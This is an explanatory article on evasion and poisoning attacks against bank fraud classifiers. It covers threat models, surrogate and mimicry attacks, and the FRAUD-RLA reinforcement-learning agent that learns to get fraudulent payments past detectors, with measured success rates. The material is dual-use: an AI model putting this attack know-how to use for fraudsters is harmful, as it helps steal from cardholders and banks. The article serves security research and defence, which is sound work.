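# Data poisoning and learned evasion attacks on deployed classifiers

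## Classifiers in use and the two ways to attack them

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. A trained classifier gets its sorting rule from a learning algorithm, which fits the rule to past examples, each with a label giving its correct category. Banks use trained classifiers to detect fraudulent payments, antivirus makers to recognise malicious programs, and online platforms to find spam and abuse. A deployed classifier is a trained classifier in live use whose output decides something, such as whether a bank blocks a payment.

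People blocked by these models have good reason to adapt. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input so that an already trained classifier mislabels it, as when a spammer misspells "lottery" to get past a filter. In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters training data so that a classifier trained on it makes the errors the attacker wants. For example, a spammer might get thousands of junk messages marked as "not spam" so that the next version of the filter lets similar messages through.

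Banks stopped £810.5 million of unauthorised fraud in the first half of 2026, while criminals stole £343.5 million, according to figures from the British banking trade body reported in *UK Finance*, an article on the payments news site The Paypers. The trade body credits authentication and behavioural analytics as well as fraud detection, so the figures don't show how much fraud the classifiers stopped.

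### One card payment, from checkout to training set

Suppose someone tries to make a €240 card payment at an online electronics shop. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system* describes five layers of control for such payments. First, the payment terminal, or its online equivalent, checks the card's status, balance and spending limit. Hand-written blocking rules then refuse some payments, such as any internet purchase from an unsecured website. Both layers work in milliseconds, and a payment that passes them goes through.

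The trained classifier runs next. The system takes the payment's raw features (amount, time, merchant country) and adds aggregated features, which the bank computes from past records, such as the cardholder's average spending or the number of purchases that day. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud on an instant-payment network, uses a fairly typical list: amount, hour, channel, whether the device and the recipient are new to the payer, 90 days of the payer's history, and the age and fraud markers of the receiving account. The classifier computes a score from these features, usually an estimated probability of fraud, and further hand-written rules add their own scores. The model is often a set of boosted decision trees, in which each small tree corrects the errors of the trees before it, as in *PixSim*. *SR-Fraud* (2026) proposes a language-model agent for fraud detection but still leaves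 the bulk screening to such models and rules, calling the agent only for risky or ambiguous cases.

The bank turns a score into a decision by setting a threshold. With a single threshold, every payment above it raises an alert. *Trusted financial data for agentic commerce* (2026) uses two thresholds. The system approves payments below the lower one, declines those at or above the upper one, and sends the rest to review. When the score decides the payment itself, an attacker learns the result at the checkout. In the Handbook's design, the score can only stop the card from being used again, so an approved payment is weak evidence about the classifier. The attacker learns the result later, from whether the card still works.

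Investigators then phone the cardholder and record the payment as "genuine" or "fraudulent", but they can check very few cases. In the industrial system behind *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018), the limit was 100 alerts a day. Most other labels depend on whether a customer eventually disputes the charge. A payment that the bank declines may never get a label. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) treats this gap as a form of censoring, in which the model's decisions determine which of its errors anyone can observe.

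The bank adds the labels to its training data and refits the model. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) describes daily updates as the usual practice. The 2018 system kept two classifiers, one for the investigators' quick feedback and one for the labels that arrived later, and combined their outputs using a weight.

The evader acts at the start of this path, before the payment reaches the bank, by choosing its amount, merchant and time of day. The poisoner acts between the decision and the next round of training, by getting records with misleading contents or wrong labels into the training data. The two attacks can overlap, because a fraudulent payment that passes and nobody disputes may enter the training set as a genuine one.

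### Counting errors when fraud is rare

If 100 of 10,000 payments are fraudulent, a model that approves every payment is right 9,900 times. Its accuracy is 99%, but it catches no fraud.

More useful measures look at the frauds and the alerts separately. Recall is the share of frauds that the model flags. Precision is the share of flagged payments that really are frauds. A false positive is a genuine payment that the model flags, and the false positive rate is the share of all genuine payments that meet this fate. Here is an invented model at three thresholds, next to the model that flags nothing:

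| Threshold | Flagged | Frauds caught | False positives | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0% | 99.0% |
| Strict | 40 | 30 | 10 | 75% | 30% | 99.2% |
| Middle | 150 | 60 | 90 | 40% | 60% | 98.7% |
| Loose | 900 | 90 | 810 | 10% | 90% | 91.8% |

At the middle threshold, the model catches 60 frauds but has lower accuracy than the model that catches none. The best row depends on how much a missed fraud and a false alarm each cost. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Threshold-based metrics* favours high precision for a system that blocks payments automatically, and high recall where humans check the alerts and can discard the false ones.

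Researchers compare models without fixing a threshold by plotting precision against recall at every threshold and taking the area under the curve, or PR-AUC. The usual estimate, average precision, multiplies each gain in recall by the precision at that point and adds up the results. For the model in the table, that is 0.30 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.01, or about 0.38. The last term covers the ten frauds that the model finds only by flagging every payment, at a precision of 1%. A model that scores payments at random would get about 0.01, the fraud rate.

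The older measure, ROC-AUC, is the area under a plot of recall against the false positive rate. It equals the chance that the model gives a random fraud a higher score than a random genuine payment. The same invented model has a ROC-AUC of 0.93, which sounds excellent. *A Controlled LLM Workflow for Evidence-Grounded Diagnosis of Risk Score Differences* (2026) also reports a gap between the two measures on less artificial data. One of its models, run on simulated card payments, has a ROC-AUC of 0.885 and an average precision of 0.635.

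The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. In the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Threshold-free metrics*, a decision tree of unlimited depth scores higher than a two-level tree on ROC-AUC (0.788 against 0.763) but much lower on average precision (0.309 against 0.496). The Handbook explains that investigators have time to check only a few payments. Its test week has 58,264 payments, and a team that checks 100 a day gets through 700, so a false positive rate above about 1% produces more false alarms than the team can check. Nearly all of the ROC curve lies above that rate, at thresholds no bank could use.

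*The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) argues for using precision and recall on unbalanced data in general. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that rarity alone doesn't make PR-AUC the better measure, and that it can unduly reward improvements in groups where positives are more common. PR-AUC seems a sensible choice for a fraud team with a fixed number of checks a day, because the top of the ranking matters most. But a bank that relied on it alone might improve its model mainly for the groups of customers with the most fraud. PR-AUCs from different datasets are also hard to compare, because the random baseline changes with the fraud rate.

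Real fraud is far rarer than one payment in a hundred. The European Central Bank's *Payments statistics* (2026) reports 47.8 billion card payments in the euro area in the second half of 2025. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus payment fraud losses rise to €3.7m* (2026) reports around nine million fraudulent payments of all kinds there in the same period, 79% of them by card. Roughly one card payment in 6,700 was therefore fraudulent, so a model that approved every card payment would be about 99.985% accurate.

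### The NIST taxonomy

All these measures describe how a model performs on frauds as they happen to arrive, not how it performs against an attacker who picks inputs to get past it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report for NIST, the US standards agency, provides vocabulary for describing such attackers. For predictive AI, meaning models that output a category or a number, it sorts attacks by the stage of learning and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge.

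Poisoning happens during training and evasion during deployment. The attacker's goal may be to break availability by making the system useless to the people who rely on it, as when a spam filter throws out so much legitimate mail that its users switch it off. The goal may also be to violate integrity by getting a particular wrong output, or to compromise privacy by extracting information about the training data or the model. Fraudsters mostly want an integrity violation, though stealing a copy of the model can help them achieve one.

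An attacker's capabilities include control over the training data, the model's parameters, its source code and the inputs it receives once deployed, as well as query access, the ability to submit inputs and observe outputs. Vassilev and colleagues list one restriction among them, the "label limit", under which the attacker can supply training examples but can't choose their labels. This is realistic for malware, because anybody can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, but antivirus signatures or another outside process assigns the label.

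A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including the training data and the model's architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond the model's outputs, and in the label-only case sees only the final decision, without a score. A gray-box attacker knows part of the system, for example which features the model uses but not its parameters. White-box attackers are rare in practice, and researchers study them mainly to learn how well a system resists attack in the worst case.

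Four common attacks fit into the scheme like this:

| Attack | What the attacker does | Stage | Goal | Capability and knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | Puts wrong labels on training examples | Training | Availability or integrity | Control of training labels; black-box is enough |
| Backdoor | Trains the model to link a trigger pattern with a chosen label, then submits inputs with the trigger | Training and deployment | Integrity | Control of training data and of later inputs; knowledge varies |
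| Surrogate attack | Finds inputs that fool an imitation of the target, then submits them to the target | Deployment | Integrity | Control of inputs, and data or queries to build the imitation; limited knowledge of the target |
| Query attack | Submits inputs and adjusts them after each output | Deployment | Integrity | Control of inputs and query access; black-box |

A surrogate model is the attacker's own imitation of the target. The attacker has white-box access to the surrogate because they built it. They rely on transfer, the tendency of an attack built against one model to work against another. Transfer happens partly because models trained for the same task learn overlapping decision boundaries, the borders in the space of inputs where the output changes from one category to the other.

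Query attacks don't require an imitation of the target. If the target returns scores, the attacker can estimate which small changes to the input lower the score. If it returns only decisions, the attacker can still search along the decision boundary, keeping changes that leave the input on the side the attacker wants. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, which they consider relatively few.

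### Reinforcement learning from a yes or a no

Reinforcement learning is a method for learning by trial and error. A program, the agent, observes a situation, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. Nobody tells the agent the right action, so it has to balance exploration (trying something new) against exploitation (repeating the best action found so far). For example, a fraudster might have 50 stolen cards and know one payment pattern that passes 40% of the time. Using every card on that pattern should yield about 20 successes. If the fraudster instead uses 20 cards to search for a better pattern and finds one that passes 80% of the time, the remaining 30 cards should yield about 24 successes. If the search finds nothing better, those 30 cards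 should yield only about 12.

A classifier that returns only accept or block can still supply the reward for training an attacker's agent. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) sets the reward at 1 when the fraud detector accepts a payment and 0 when it blocks one. The average reward is then the share of attempts that succeed, so an agent that learns to raise its reward is learning to evade. A 0 gives no hint of how close the payment came to being accepted, and most small changes to a blocked payment leave it blocked. The agent can still learn because its policy draws each action from a probability distribution, and the share of accepted draws changes gradually as the distribution shifts. Training moves probability towards the kinds of action that earned a 1. This takes a large number of attempts, because each answer carries at most one bit of information.

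### From spam filters to live targets

Early research on evasion focused on spam. Vassilev and colleagues date the early known instances to 1988, with work by Kearns and Li, and to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and separately Lowd and Meek, showed that senders could get past linear spam filters, which add up a weight for each feature of a message. The first known poisoning attack came in 2006, against software that generated signatures for network worms. In 2008 Nelson and colleagues poisoned a spam filter with junk messages containing long runs of words from ordinary email, and the retrained filter began to reject legitimate mail.

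Attacks on images came later. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues and Biggio and colleagues independently used gradients, which measure how a model's output responds to small changes in its input, to compute inputs that a model gets wrong. Szegedy's group called these inputs adversarial examples and showed that a neural network could misclassify a picture after changes too slight for a person to notice. Much of the research since then has used images and assumed that the model is fixed, that the attacker can make many free queries, and that the change must be invisible. Lunghi and colleagues argue that these assumptions fit card fraud poorly.

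A deployed classifier is retrained over time, so a pattern that evades it today may fail after the next update. But retraining also gives attackers a chance to poison the classifier, and the few documented poisoning cases depend on it. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to try to corrupt Gmail's spam filter. In another incident, someone submitted near-copies of a ransomware family to the file-scanning service VirusTotal so that classifiers would mislabel it. Both systems updated continuously on newly received samples.

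A live system may also respond slowly, or not at all. A spam filter can drop a message without telling the sender. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) studied a real card-fraud system and found that the bank had blocked only 1% of compromised cards within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day, and most of the rest within a week to ten days. A fraudster whose card still works after an hour has therefore learned very little about whether the bank has noticed the fraud.

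A researcher can send an image classifier a thousand trial inputs before choosing the one to use, but every trial against a payment system is a real attempted fraud, and if it fails, the bank may block the card. But as Lunghi and colleagues point out, investigators look at so few payments that a fraudulent one needn't appear normal to a human, as long as it passes the automatic checks.

It is much less clear how often real attackers use anything this elaborate. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of a commercial phishing-page detector, which found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and showed no sign of using optimisation. The sample excludes pages that the detector had confidently passed as harmless, which would include the most successful attacks.

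## What an attacker of a bank's fraud detector can see, change and afford

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows, can change and can afford. A payment fraudster wants the bank to accept a fraudulent payment as genuine, preferably a large one. The other three parts vary a great deal. An attacker who can set every number the classifier uses has a much easier job than one who can only type an amount into a checkout page, so a success rate means little unless you know which attacker the researchers assumed.

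### Picking the payment but not its features

Most of the detectors tested in *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, 2020) combine a transfer's raw features with more than 25 aggregated ones. A thief who has taken over an account submits only the raw record, with its amount, time and payee. The bank's software computes the aggregated features from the account's history, which the thief can't edit.

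Suppose the customer has made three transfers this week, worth €300 in total, and the thief wants to send €400. That would bring the week's count to four, its total to €700 and its average to €175. Suppose also that the classifier would accept a €400 transfer if the weekly average were only €100. The thief could bring the average down to about €100 by adding three transfers of €1, but that would raise the count to seven, and each extra transfer would also have to get past the detector.

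Attack algorithms designed for images adjust whichever features help. Applied to a bank, they can produce a combination of values that no real transfer would produce. Carminati and colleagues also measured how well such algorithms would work for an insider who could write aggregated records directly into the bank's system. Two of the three algorithms got more than 98% of frauds past a neural network. But only about 16% of the altered frauds also got past a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, even though it was trained on the same data and features.

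An attacker can neither see nor change some aggregated features. Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, give the example of the recent number of frauds at a payment terminal, which neither customers nor fraudsters normally know. In the later *FRAUD-RLA* paper, Lunghi and colleagues measured the effect of putting aggregates outside the attacker's control. They used simulated card payments and a simple attack that draws its values from the pattern of genuine payments. The best version of the attack got 86% of its payments past a random forest when it could set every feature, but only 26% when it couldn't set the customer and terminal aggregates. Against a neural network, the rate fell from 90% to 33%. Half the simulated payments were frauds, so these percentages don't apply to a real bank, but the size of the drop suggests that aggregation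 is a considerable defence against this kind of attack.

### Six kinds of knowledge

Paladini, Monti and colleagues, in *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (2023), divide the attacker's knowledge into six parts. The group, at the Politecnico di Milano, then defines three levels of attacker:

| What the attacker may know | Black-box | Gray-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| The features, including how the bank aggregates them | No | Yes | Yes |
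| The learning algorithm | No | No | Yes |
| The model's parameters and settings | No | No | Yes |
| The training data | No | No | Yes |
| The victims' past transactions | Some | Some | All |
| The update schedule | No | Yes | Yes |

The 2020 study used only the first five. The update schedule mattered once the group began studying poisoning, because altered records have no effect until the bank retrains its model.

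The black-box attacker described by Carminati and colleagues can read the victim's recent transactions and has a separate set of bank transfers for training a surrogate of the bank's detector. They assume the attacker sees one month of history, an average of 18 transfers per victim, which a thief could get through malware or a stolen login. They consider the separate dataset harder to obtain, because banks rarely release one. Their example of a white-box attacker is an intern at the bank who has collected complete information about the detector.

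The card fraudster in *FRAUD-RLA* doesn't fit any of the three columns. Lunghi and colleagues assume the fraudster may know how the bank builds its features, but not the trained model's weights or the card's history. Security researchers usually assume that any secret may leak. Lunghi and colleagues accept that a skilled attacker could find out almost anything, but argue that doing so wouldn't scale to enough cards to threaten the whole system. They add that most fraudsters don't seem to adapt their first fraud on a stolen card to the cardholder's habits. The argument about scale is convincing for card histories, which a thief has to steal separately for each victim, but weaker for the bank's list of features, which one dishonest employee could leak to everybody.

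### What a wrong guess costs

Every query to a payment system is a real attempted fraud, so wrong guesses use up cards. Suppose a search takes 1,000 queries, which Vassilev and colleagues treat as relatively low, and the bank blocks the card on half of them. The fraudster has used up 500 cards to find one payment that passes. Many image attacks search the decision boundary around one example at a time, so they would need about as many queries again for the next input. A fraudster needs a pattern that works on a whole batch of cards, and must find it before running out of cards.

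If an attacker works slowly, the bank may retrain its model before the attacker finds transactions that evade it. Automatic checks also limit how often anyone can use a card, as Lunghi and colleagues pointed out in 2023. With unlimited cards, a fraudster could use each one once and learn quickly enough to finish before the model changed. The 2023 paper leaves open how many cards an attacker would need to pose a realistic threat. The *FRAUD-RLA* experiments, which run to 4,000 attempts, partly answer that question for one kind of attacker.

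Lunghi and colleagues stress that people review few payments, which gives the fraudster one large advantage. Someone attacking an image classifier can't use most of the changes that would fool it, because the image has to look unaltered, but a payment can look absurd if its score is low enough that nobody reads it.

### When an investigator matters after all

That last claim holds for a single payment that the classifier scores as harmless. It needs qualifying in several other situations.

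The 2023 paper points out that a bank can accept a payment and still block the card after an investigator has reviewed the payment. A pattern that gets through the checkout but regularly attracts investigators will therefore seem to work until the cards are blocked. *FRAUD-RLA* assumes a simpler bank, which makes one immediate decision on the payment and the card together.

Human review also matters more when the theft takes several payments. If each payment independently has a 63% chance of passing, ten payments will all pass only about 1% of the time. One alert is enough for an investigator to phone the customer and discover the other nine. The attacker therefore has a reason to make every payment look plausible, including the ones they expect the classifier to pass.

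Some banks send payments with mid-range scores to human reviewers, as in the two-threshold system described earlier, so an attacker whose payment falls in that range has to convince a person. Cardholders also review payments when they check their statements. A cardholder who reports an unfamiliar shop can't undo the approval, but the complaint may make the card useless to the attacker and correct the payment's label in the training data.

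Lunghi and colleagues seem right about one-off purchases on many stolen cards when the bank decides automatically. Their argument is much less persuasive when a thief wants to empty one account over several weeks.

### Mimicking the customer

In earlier attacks on banks, fraudsters avoided most of the costly guessing by collecting data in advance. In a mimicry attack, the fraudster studies genuine transactions and makes fraudulent ones resemble them. This requires neither examples of fraud nor labels, because nearly every payment in an ordinary sample is genuine. In the *FRAUD-RLA* simulations, a mimicry attack fitted to 1,000 payments did about as well as one fitted to the full training set.

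Carminati, Polino and colleagues (2018), in *Security Evaluation of a Banking Fraud Analysis System*, tried mimicry against Banksealer, a detector that ranks transactions by how far they depart from a customer's habits. It builds one profile from the customer's own past, another from groups of similar customers, and a third from the timing of transactions. The simulated attacker knew how the detector worked and hid a considerable number of frauds, but Banksealer still caught up to 80% of the total with a false positive rate below 10%.

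A 10% limit is very loose. In the Fraud Detection Handbook's example, a rate above about 1% produced more false alarms than the team could check. If Banksealer needed a rate close to 10% to catch those frauds, a real team would never have checked many of them.

### Rehearsing against a surrogate

In the 2020 study, the attacker trains a surrogate model, called an Oracle, on an old set of bank transfers and uses the victim's history to work out the aggregated features of each planned transfer. The attacker drops any transfer that the surrogate rates as fraudulent and submits the rest to the bank. The attacker has full control over only the amount and the time, because the money has to go to an account that the attacker controls and the customer has never paid before.

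The researchers used data from one banking group. They trained the detectors on transfers from October 2014 to January 2015 and tested them against the attack in February's data. They trained the black-box attacker's surrogate model on the group's transfers from 2012 and 2013. They had no labelled frauds, so they worked with bank staff to create synthetic ones. They assumed the bank could inspect 1% of transfers, so they counted the highest-scoring 1% as flagged.

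In one scenario, the black-box attacker wanted to make 20 transfers of €2,500 from each of 80 customers' accounts. The table compares the results with each detector's recall on ordinary synthetic frauds. An attack on a customer counts as detected if the bank flags any of the 20 transfers.

| Detector | Recall on ordinary frauds | Attack transfers accepted | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 96% | 63% | 93% |
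| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 94% | 80% | 69% |
| Active learning (uses analysts' feedback) | 90% | 54% | 100% |
| Neural network | 87% | 85% | 44% |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum of features) | 46% | 100% | 0% |
| Banksealer | 12% | 95% | 6% |

The most striking acceptance rates are partly misleading. Banksealer accepted 95% of the attack transfers, but it also missed 88% of ordinary frauds, so the attacker's preparation made little difference. Carminati and colleagues explain that they couldn't tune Banksealer like the other models and kept the bank analysts' settings, which mainly treated transfers from abroad as suspicious. The random forest is better evidence that the attack works, because it caught 96% of ordinary frauds but only 37% of the attack transfers. It still detected 93% of the attacks, since most included at least one transfer that it flagged.

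Fewer, larger transfers worked better for the thieves. With five transfers of €15,000 per customer, the random forest detected 68% of attacks and the active-learning model 36%. The total amounts stolen in the two scenarios can't be compared directly, because the thieves were after €24 million in this one and €4 million in the first. Against the random forest, they got about a third of the €24 million and about a sixth of the €4 million.

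Extra knowledge helped the attacker surprisingly little until it was complete. In the first scenario, learning the bank's features raised the share of transfers accepted by the random forest from 63% to 65%. A white-box attacker had a 100% acceptance rate against every detector, which follows almost automatically from rehearsing on an exact copy. But the detectors differed in how many transfers the attacker could attempt. The copy of the random forest let through 39% of the transfers the attacker wanted to make, while the copy of the logistic regression let through more than 99%. A good detector can therefore limit losses even to an attacker who knows everything about it.

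This evidence comes from tests of decade-old detectors against invented frauds at one bank. The black-box attacker's surrogate learned from the target bank's own older records, which made the attack easier than "black-box" suggests. Carminati and colleagues note that real banks have more data and retrain regularly, so the experiment may underestimate their detectors. They consider the attack hard to carry out in practice because of the data it needs and the risk of getting caught.

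*Foe for Fraud* (2025) tests whether attacks transfer between card-fraud models. It computes small changes to records to fool one model, then tries the successful ones on a model of a different type, whose structure the attacker doesn't know. The altered records are a threat only if somebody could make payments that produce them.

### Loans, money laundering and identity checks

Other financial classifiers give the attacker different powers. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks on financial AI into 17 types by the stage of the system's life at which they occur. It covers credit scoring, money-laundering detection and identity verification as well as payment fraud. For each, it helps to ask who controls the inputs and who supplies the labels.

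A loan applicant fills in their own income, employer and reason for borrowing, although the lender may check some of it. Their record of past repayments comes from other lenders, and the applicant can improve it only by borrowing and repaying. A business borrower can change more because it prepares its own accounts. One attack type in the survey alters financial reports while keeping the figures consistent with accounting rules. The label depends mostly on whether the borrower repays, so the lender has to wait for it. A patient fraudster could earn some good labels by repaying small loans, but each one takes months and money. Rejected applicants never produce a repayment label.

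Money launderers have an advantage over card thieves because the account history is their own. They choose the amounts, dates and counterparties, and over time those choices become the aggregated features. A launderer can therefore arrange in advance the weekly average that stopped the thief in the earlier example. The labels usually come from the bank's investigators, who decide whether an alert warrants a report to the authorities. There's rarely a victim to complain about a payment the system missed, so the bank may treat it as legitimate indefinitely. But the launderer gets poor feedback too, because many countries forbid banks from telling customers that they have been reported.

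In a remote identity check, the applicant supplies a photograph of a document and often a video of their face. Attacks on these checks resemble image attacks much more closely than card fraud does, because the attacker controls nearly the whole input and a member of staff may look at it. A fake therefore has to fool both the model and any person who checks it. The survey by Zeng and colleagues covers deepfakes of this kind and poisoned authentication images that contain a hidden trigger. Labels may come from staff who review doubtful cases, or much later, when the bank discovers that an account holder doesn't exist.

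The survey also covers a more powerful attacker, who takes part in the training itself. In federated learning, several institutions train a shared model by exchanging updates to it while keeping their customer records private. A dishonest institution, or someone who has broken into an honest one's systems, can send corrupted updates, which an ordinary customer cannot do.

### Guidance from regulators and MITRE

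On April 17, 2026, three American bank regulators, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC, replaced the framework that banks had used since 2011 to manage the risks of their models. Their joint *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) also supersedes a separate statement on models for money-laundering compliance. The agencies withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models as well, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

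The guidance applies to models for lending decisions and fraud detection, but the agencies left generative and agentic AI out of it, according to American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*. If a bank added a language-model agent to its fraud team, as *SR-Fraud* proposes, the guidance would cover its older classifier but not the agent. The agencies still expect banks to choose suitable controls for whatever the guidance leaves out.

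More guidance may follow. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) describes an OCC report that names data poisoning among the governance problems of more advanced AI. The three agencies also announced plans to ask for information about how banks manage the risks of AI models. ABA Banking Journal (2026) reports that banks can meanwhile use a version of NIST's AI risk framework adapted to finance, which includes a questionnaire on AI adoption and a matrix of risks and controls. *Generative and Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, from Canada's banking supervisor OSFI, suggests that institutions include the misuse of AI in their threat modelling and adversarial testing. Its example is prompt injection, which doesn't threaten a set of boosted trees scoring card payments because the attacker has to put instructions into text that a language model will read.

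In April 2026 the MITRE Corporation, a US non-profit research organisation, published a framework that deals more directly with how fraudsters work. *MITRE Fight Fraud Framework (MITRE F3)* (Bergeron, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) divides their activity into seven goals: reconnaissance, developing resources, gaining access, evading defences, positioning, execution and monetisation. Positioning covers what fraudsters do between getting into an account and committing the fraud, such as collecting information or changing the account's settings. The Milan attacker's month of reading the victim's transactions would count as positioning.

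In a foreword, Dan Stiving, a head of cybercrime and fraud intelligence, writes that criminals work together to probe institutions' defences and scale up as soon as they find an opening, so an isolated problem can become a serious attack within hours. This is a practitioner's account, and Stiving doesn't say whether the criminals use machine learning, but he describes the same trade-off between searching for a weakness and exploiting it.

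The framework includes only techniques whose effects the institution can see during the incident. That rule is sensible for investigators, but it probably leaves out the surrogate, because the attacker rehearses with it on their own computer.

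## Reinforcement learning against payment fraud detectors

The attacker in the Milan experiments needed a dataset of bank transfers to train a surrogate and a way to read each victim's history, and most card thieves have neither. Lunghi and colleagues designed FRAUD-RLA, published in February 2025, for a thief who has a supply of stolen cards and learns only from which payments go through.

### A payment as a one-step decision

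FRAUD-RLA splits each transaction's features into three groups. The fraudster chooses the controllable features, such as the amount. The fraudster can see but not change the known features, such as details of the card. The unknown features, such as the card's recent spending, affect the bank's decision, but the fraudster can't see them.

In each attempt, the agent observes the known features and chooses values for the controllable ones. The bank adds the unknown features and checks the full record with a classifier and a set of rules. The agent receives a reward of 1 if both accept the payment and 0 if the bank blocks it. The next attempt starts over with different known and unknown features.

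This is a partially observable Markov decision process with a single step, because the agent sees only part of the transaction and the bank's answer ends the episode. The agent therefore needs no memory of earlier payments on a card. It also can't learn to plan ahead, for example by making a small purchase today to prepare for a large one tomorrow.

The unknown features act as noise. A choice that passes on one card may fail on another with a more suspicious history. The agent can learn which choices pass most often across all the cards it gets, but not which payment will pass.

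### Proximal policy optimisation

Lunghi and colleagues train the agent with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that handles continuous actions, such as a payment amount in euros, and usually needs little tuning. PPO trains two small neural networks. The actor turns the known features into a probability distribution over possible payments, and the agent draws its next payment from that distribution. The critic predicts the average reward for a card with those features.

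Training compares each result with the critic's prediction. Suppose the prediction is 0.3, meaning that payments on this kind of card pass about 30% of the time. If the payment passes, the result is 0.7 better than expected, and training makes similar payments considerably more likely. If the bank blocks it, the result is 0.3 worse, and similar payments become a little less likely. Later, when the prediction has risen to 0.9, another success changes very little, but a failure makes similar payments much less likely.

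The "proximal" in proximal policy optimization (PPO) refers to a limit on how far the policy moves in one update. PPO divides the new probability of each past action by the old one. Once this ratio has moved more than a set margin from 1, often 20%, moving it further in the same direction no longer improves the objective. Without such a limit, three payments that succeeded by luck could erase most of what the agent had learned.

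Most similar agents learn only the average value for each part of an action, and researchers set the spread by hand. FRAUD-RLA also learns a covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary together. Suppose a detector accepts small payments in the morning and large ones in the evening but blocks the other two combinations. An agent that draws the amount and the hour independently will choose a blocked combination about half the time, even if it has found the right range for each. An agent with a covariance matrix can learn to draw large amounts together with late hours. Lunghi and colleagues give the example of a luxury shop, whose location is associated with certain amounts and types of card. The agent has to learn such patterns from the bank's responses because the fraudster has no dataset to find them in.

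### Three datasets, two detectors and a rule

The experiments use three sources of data:

- Simulated card payments from the Fraud Detection Handbook's generator, in which customers buy things at terminals and the generator inserts frauds according to set patterns. This is the only source whose features keep their meaning, so the researchers could separate the payment's own features from the customer and terminal aggregates.
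- About 250,000 real payments by European cardholders in September 2013. To protect privacy, the publishers recombined most of the original columns into new ones that have no plain meaning. Lunghi and colleagues therefore decided at random which features the attacker could control, know or not know.
- Artificial clusters of points with no connection to payments, which allowed them to vary the number of features and how clearly the two classes separate.

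The detectors were a random forest and a neural network, with recall of 82% and 81% respectively on ordinary simulated frauds. To stop the agent from succeeding with unrealistic values, a separate rule rejected any payment with a feature among the 10% most extreme values in the training data. The rule must be looser than this suggests, because on the real card data up to 99% of payments generated to match the pattern of genuine ones passed both the rule and the random forest.

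The agent used the same settings on every dataset because the researchers assumed a real attacker couldn't tune it in advance. They reported its average success over the first 300, 1,000 and 4,000 attempts, including early failures, and compared it with the mimicry attacks described earlier. The mimicry figures below come from the best of several versions in each setting. An attacker wouldn't know beforehand which version was best, so the comparison somewhat favors mimicry.

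### Why the network fell and the forest held

The results on simulated payments depend heavily on which aggregated features the attacker controls. In this table, the attacker sets every feature except the hidden ones:

| Hidden aggregates | Detector | First 300 | First 1,000 | First 4,000 | Best mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random forest | 15% | 37% | 75% | 86% |
| None | Neural network | 72% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
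| Terminal | Random forest | 12% | 28% | 53% | 57% |
| Terminal | Neural network | 64% | 85% | 91% | 60% |
| Customer | Random forest | 32% | 57% | 74% | 66% |
| Customer | Neural network | 79% | 90% | 92% | 75% |
| Both | Random forest | 24% | 25% | 28% | 26% |
| Both | Neural network | 80% | 93% | 97% | 33% |

The last two rows are the most realistic, since a card thief normally controls neither kind of aggregate. Against the neural network, the agent got 80% of its first 300 payments through and 97% of all 4,000. Against the random forest, its average success rate rose from 25% after 1,000 attempts to 28% after 4,000, which implies about 29% over the last 3,000. The random forest already missed about 18% of ordinary frauds, so the agent had gained very little.

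A likely explanation is that the two models relied on different features. All the versions of mimicry scored between 23% and 26% against the random forest in this setting, which suggests that the payment's own details hardly affected the decision. If most of the signal lies in the customer's and the terminal's histories, an attacker who can't change those histories has almost nothing to learn. A decision tree can work this way, because once it has sent a payment down a branch based on the terminal's record, it may never test the amount. A neural network adds up contributions from its features, so favourable payment details can outweigh a bad history. The agent apparently found such details and reused them on card after card.

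This is an inference from the pattern of results, because Lunghi and colleagues didn't measure which features each detector relied on. Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) support it in *FraudBench* with a different kind of attack, which uses full knowledge of the neural network it targets. On a set of online payments, the attack produced about 94 valid records that fooled the network when it could change any feature, but only about 4 when it was limited to features a real attacker could change. On a set of loan applications, it produced more than 2,800 under the same kind of restriction. They conclude that an attacker's success depends on how much the features the attacker can change overlap with those that predict fraud.

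The agent did better against the neural network when it controlled fewer features (97% versus 89%), probably because the search was easier. With fewer values to choose, it has fewer combinations to explore and fewer chances to break the rule about extreme values.

The two detectors had equal recall, so a bank that tested both on past frauds would have had no reason to prefer the forest. The bank might have picked the network because it was faster or easier to update.

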